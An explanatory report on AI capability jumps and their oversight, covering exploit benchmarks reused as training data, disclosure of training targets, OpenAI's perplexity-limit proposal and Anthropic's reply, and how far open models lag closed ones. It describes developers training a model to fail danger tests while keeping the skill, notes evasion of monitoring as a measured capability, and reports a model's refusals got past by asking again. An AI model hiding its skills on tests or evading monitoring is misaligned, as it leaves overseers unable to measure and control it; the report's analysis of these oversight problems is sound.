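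The test requires access to the model's weights, a set of dangerous training tasks and people skilled at training models. It also creates a more dangerous model, which the tester must protect from theft.

### When a danger test becomes training material

A good danger test already has almost everything a training environment needs, so a developer could train on its exploit tests with little extra work. At the usual prices, buying 898 tasks, the number in ExploitGym, would cost about $180,000 to $1.8 million.

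Training on the test would raise the skill the test was meant to detect. It would also make the score a poor measure of how the model does on new targets, because testers couldn't tell general improvement from familiarity with those particular flaws. Even if the developer never trains on the tasks directly, test results still influence the training if it tries several training recipes and keeps the one with the best exploit score.

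A developer that wants a low danger score may be tempted to train the model to refuse or fail the test's tasks while leaving the underlying skill in place. Training a copy of the model on those tasks could expose this, because a skill the model already has should return much faster than a new one would develop.

Publishing tests makes this problem harder to avoid. Cheng and colleagues released the tasks and software for their smart-contract benchmark and called for more high-quality public tests. Outsiders need public tests to check developers' claims, but any developer can also train on them. A partial remedy is a private set of new tasks, written after training has finished and held by someone other than the developer. OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, which uses recent software flaws, follows the same idea.

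### What disclosure of training targets would add

A developer knows its training targets before training, while test scores come afterward. If it disclosed that security tasks had risen from almost none to 4% of its reinforcement learning tasks, testers could prepare harder security tests before the model was ready and examine saved versions of it more often.

A percentage alone isn't enough, because the same exploit tasks can teach a strong coder far more than a weak one. A useful disclosure would therefore give, for each kind of task:

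- the number of tasks and attempts
- the success rate at the start and end of training
- whether the reward was for finding, fixing or exploiting a flaw

Disclosure would also help people judge after a jump whether it was a by-product of other training, and so whether other developers should expect a similar one.

Developers have commercial reasons to object to disclosing their training tasks, but broad categories like those Xiaomi published would reveal less than the tasks themselves. Outsiders would still need some way to check the figures. Disclosure also can't help predict skills that arise from unrelated training, so it would supplement danger tests rather than replace them.

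### The proposal to limit perplexity

All these methods require testers to guess which skills might become dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the guess. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the average:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q_i$$

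Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $q_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects important new abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and writes that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would cross a limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), OpenAI leaders Sam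 Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on 30 November, with safeguards before each step up.

OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on part of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old pace, log-perplexity would take 11 months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new pace, it would take less than seven weeks, which leaves very little time to develop tests for unknown abilities. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the change of pace may come from how OpenAI measured perplexity. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on.

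Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 105. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 0.81 and 0.66, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a per-token comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit.

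*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers either. Suppose two models answer the same two questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 60% both times, so its preferred answer is always right and its average log-loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answers 99% and 45%, so it gets one question wrong, but its average log-loss is only 0.40 and its perplexity is therefore lower.

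### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea and published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan agrees that perplexity helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly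 three years apart. A limit would have given no warning of the reasoning models that arrived in between. The same post quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

A developer could also make a model's perplexity worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be very capable yet have infinite perplexity. An auditor would easily notice the missing letter, but might miss a subtler change to the training data.

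Kaplan's third objection is the most relevant to capability jumps. He argues that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that a model will act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, he said, according to 凤凰网. Reinforcement learning is also the stage in which a developer can raise one skill far ahead of the others. A limit on perplexity could therefore slow broad improvement and give developers more reason to produce narrow jumps.

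It is uncertain how much progress would continue under a limit. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open reasoning models with similar perplexity and found that their general capability rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behave the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The reduction could be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining might work harder on everything else.

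Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, provided that an independent body enforces it. They also note that a limit could cause a jump, because developers would go on discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from using. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, models could improve very quickly, much as a neglected skill does when a developer starts to train it. The group would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

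Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the criticism suggests, because Pachocki had already proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements would detect much of what perplexity misses. But overall capability, like perplexity, is a general measure, so limits of this kind still need separate tests for each dangerous skill.

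### How much time a warning gives

Once a closed model makes a jump, its developer can restrict access to it. That protection lasts until anyone can download a model with similar skills. AISI found that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests in mid-2026.

The lag depends on the model and the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on short tasks, but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, on The Last Ones. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly smaller.

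An attacker using a weaker open model can make up some of the gap by retrying. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. A developer can't withdraw an open model or monitor its use once people have copied it.

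If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds for Mythos Preview, an equally skilled open model would appear between August and November 2026. This assumes that open developers can reproduce the jump as quickly as they reproduced earlier, steadier progress. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend for security. If open models only kept to the old trend, they would need those seven months as well, and would catch up 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, which overlaps with both ranges.

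The two calculations differ in whether the jump is easy to copy, which depends on what caused it. AISI measured the lag against closed models released up to February 2026, before the jump, and warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did.
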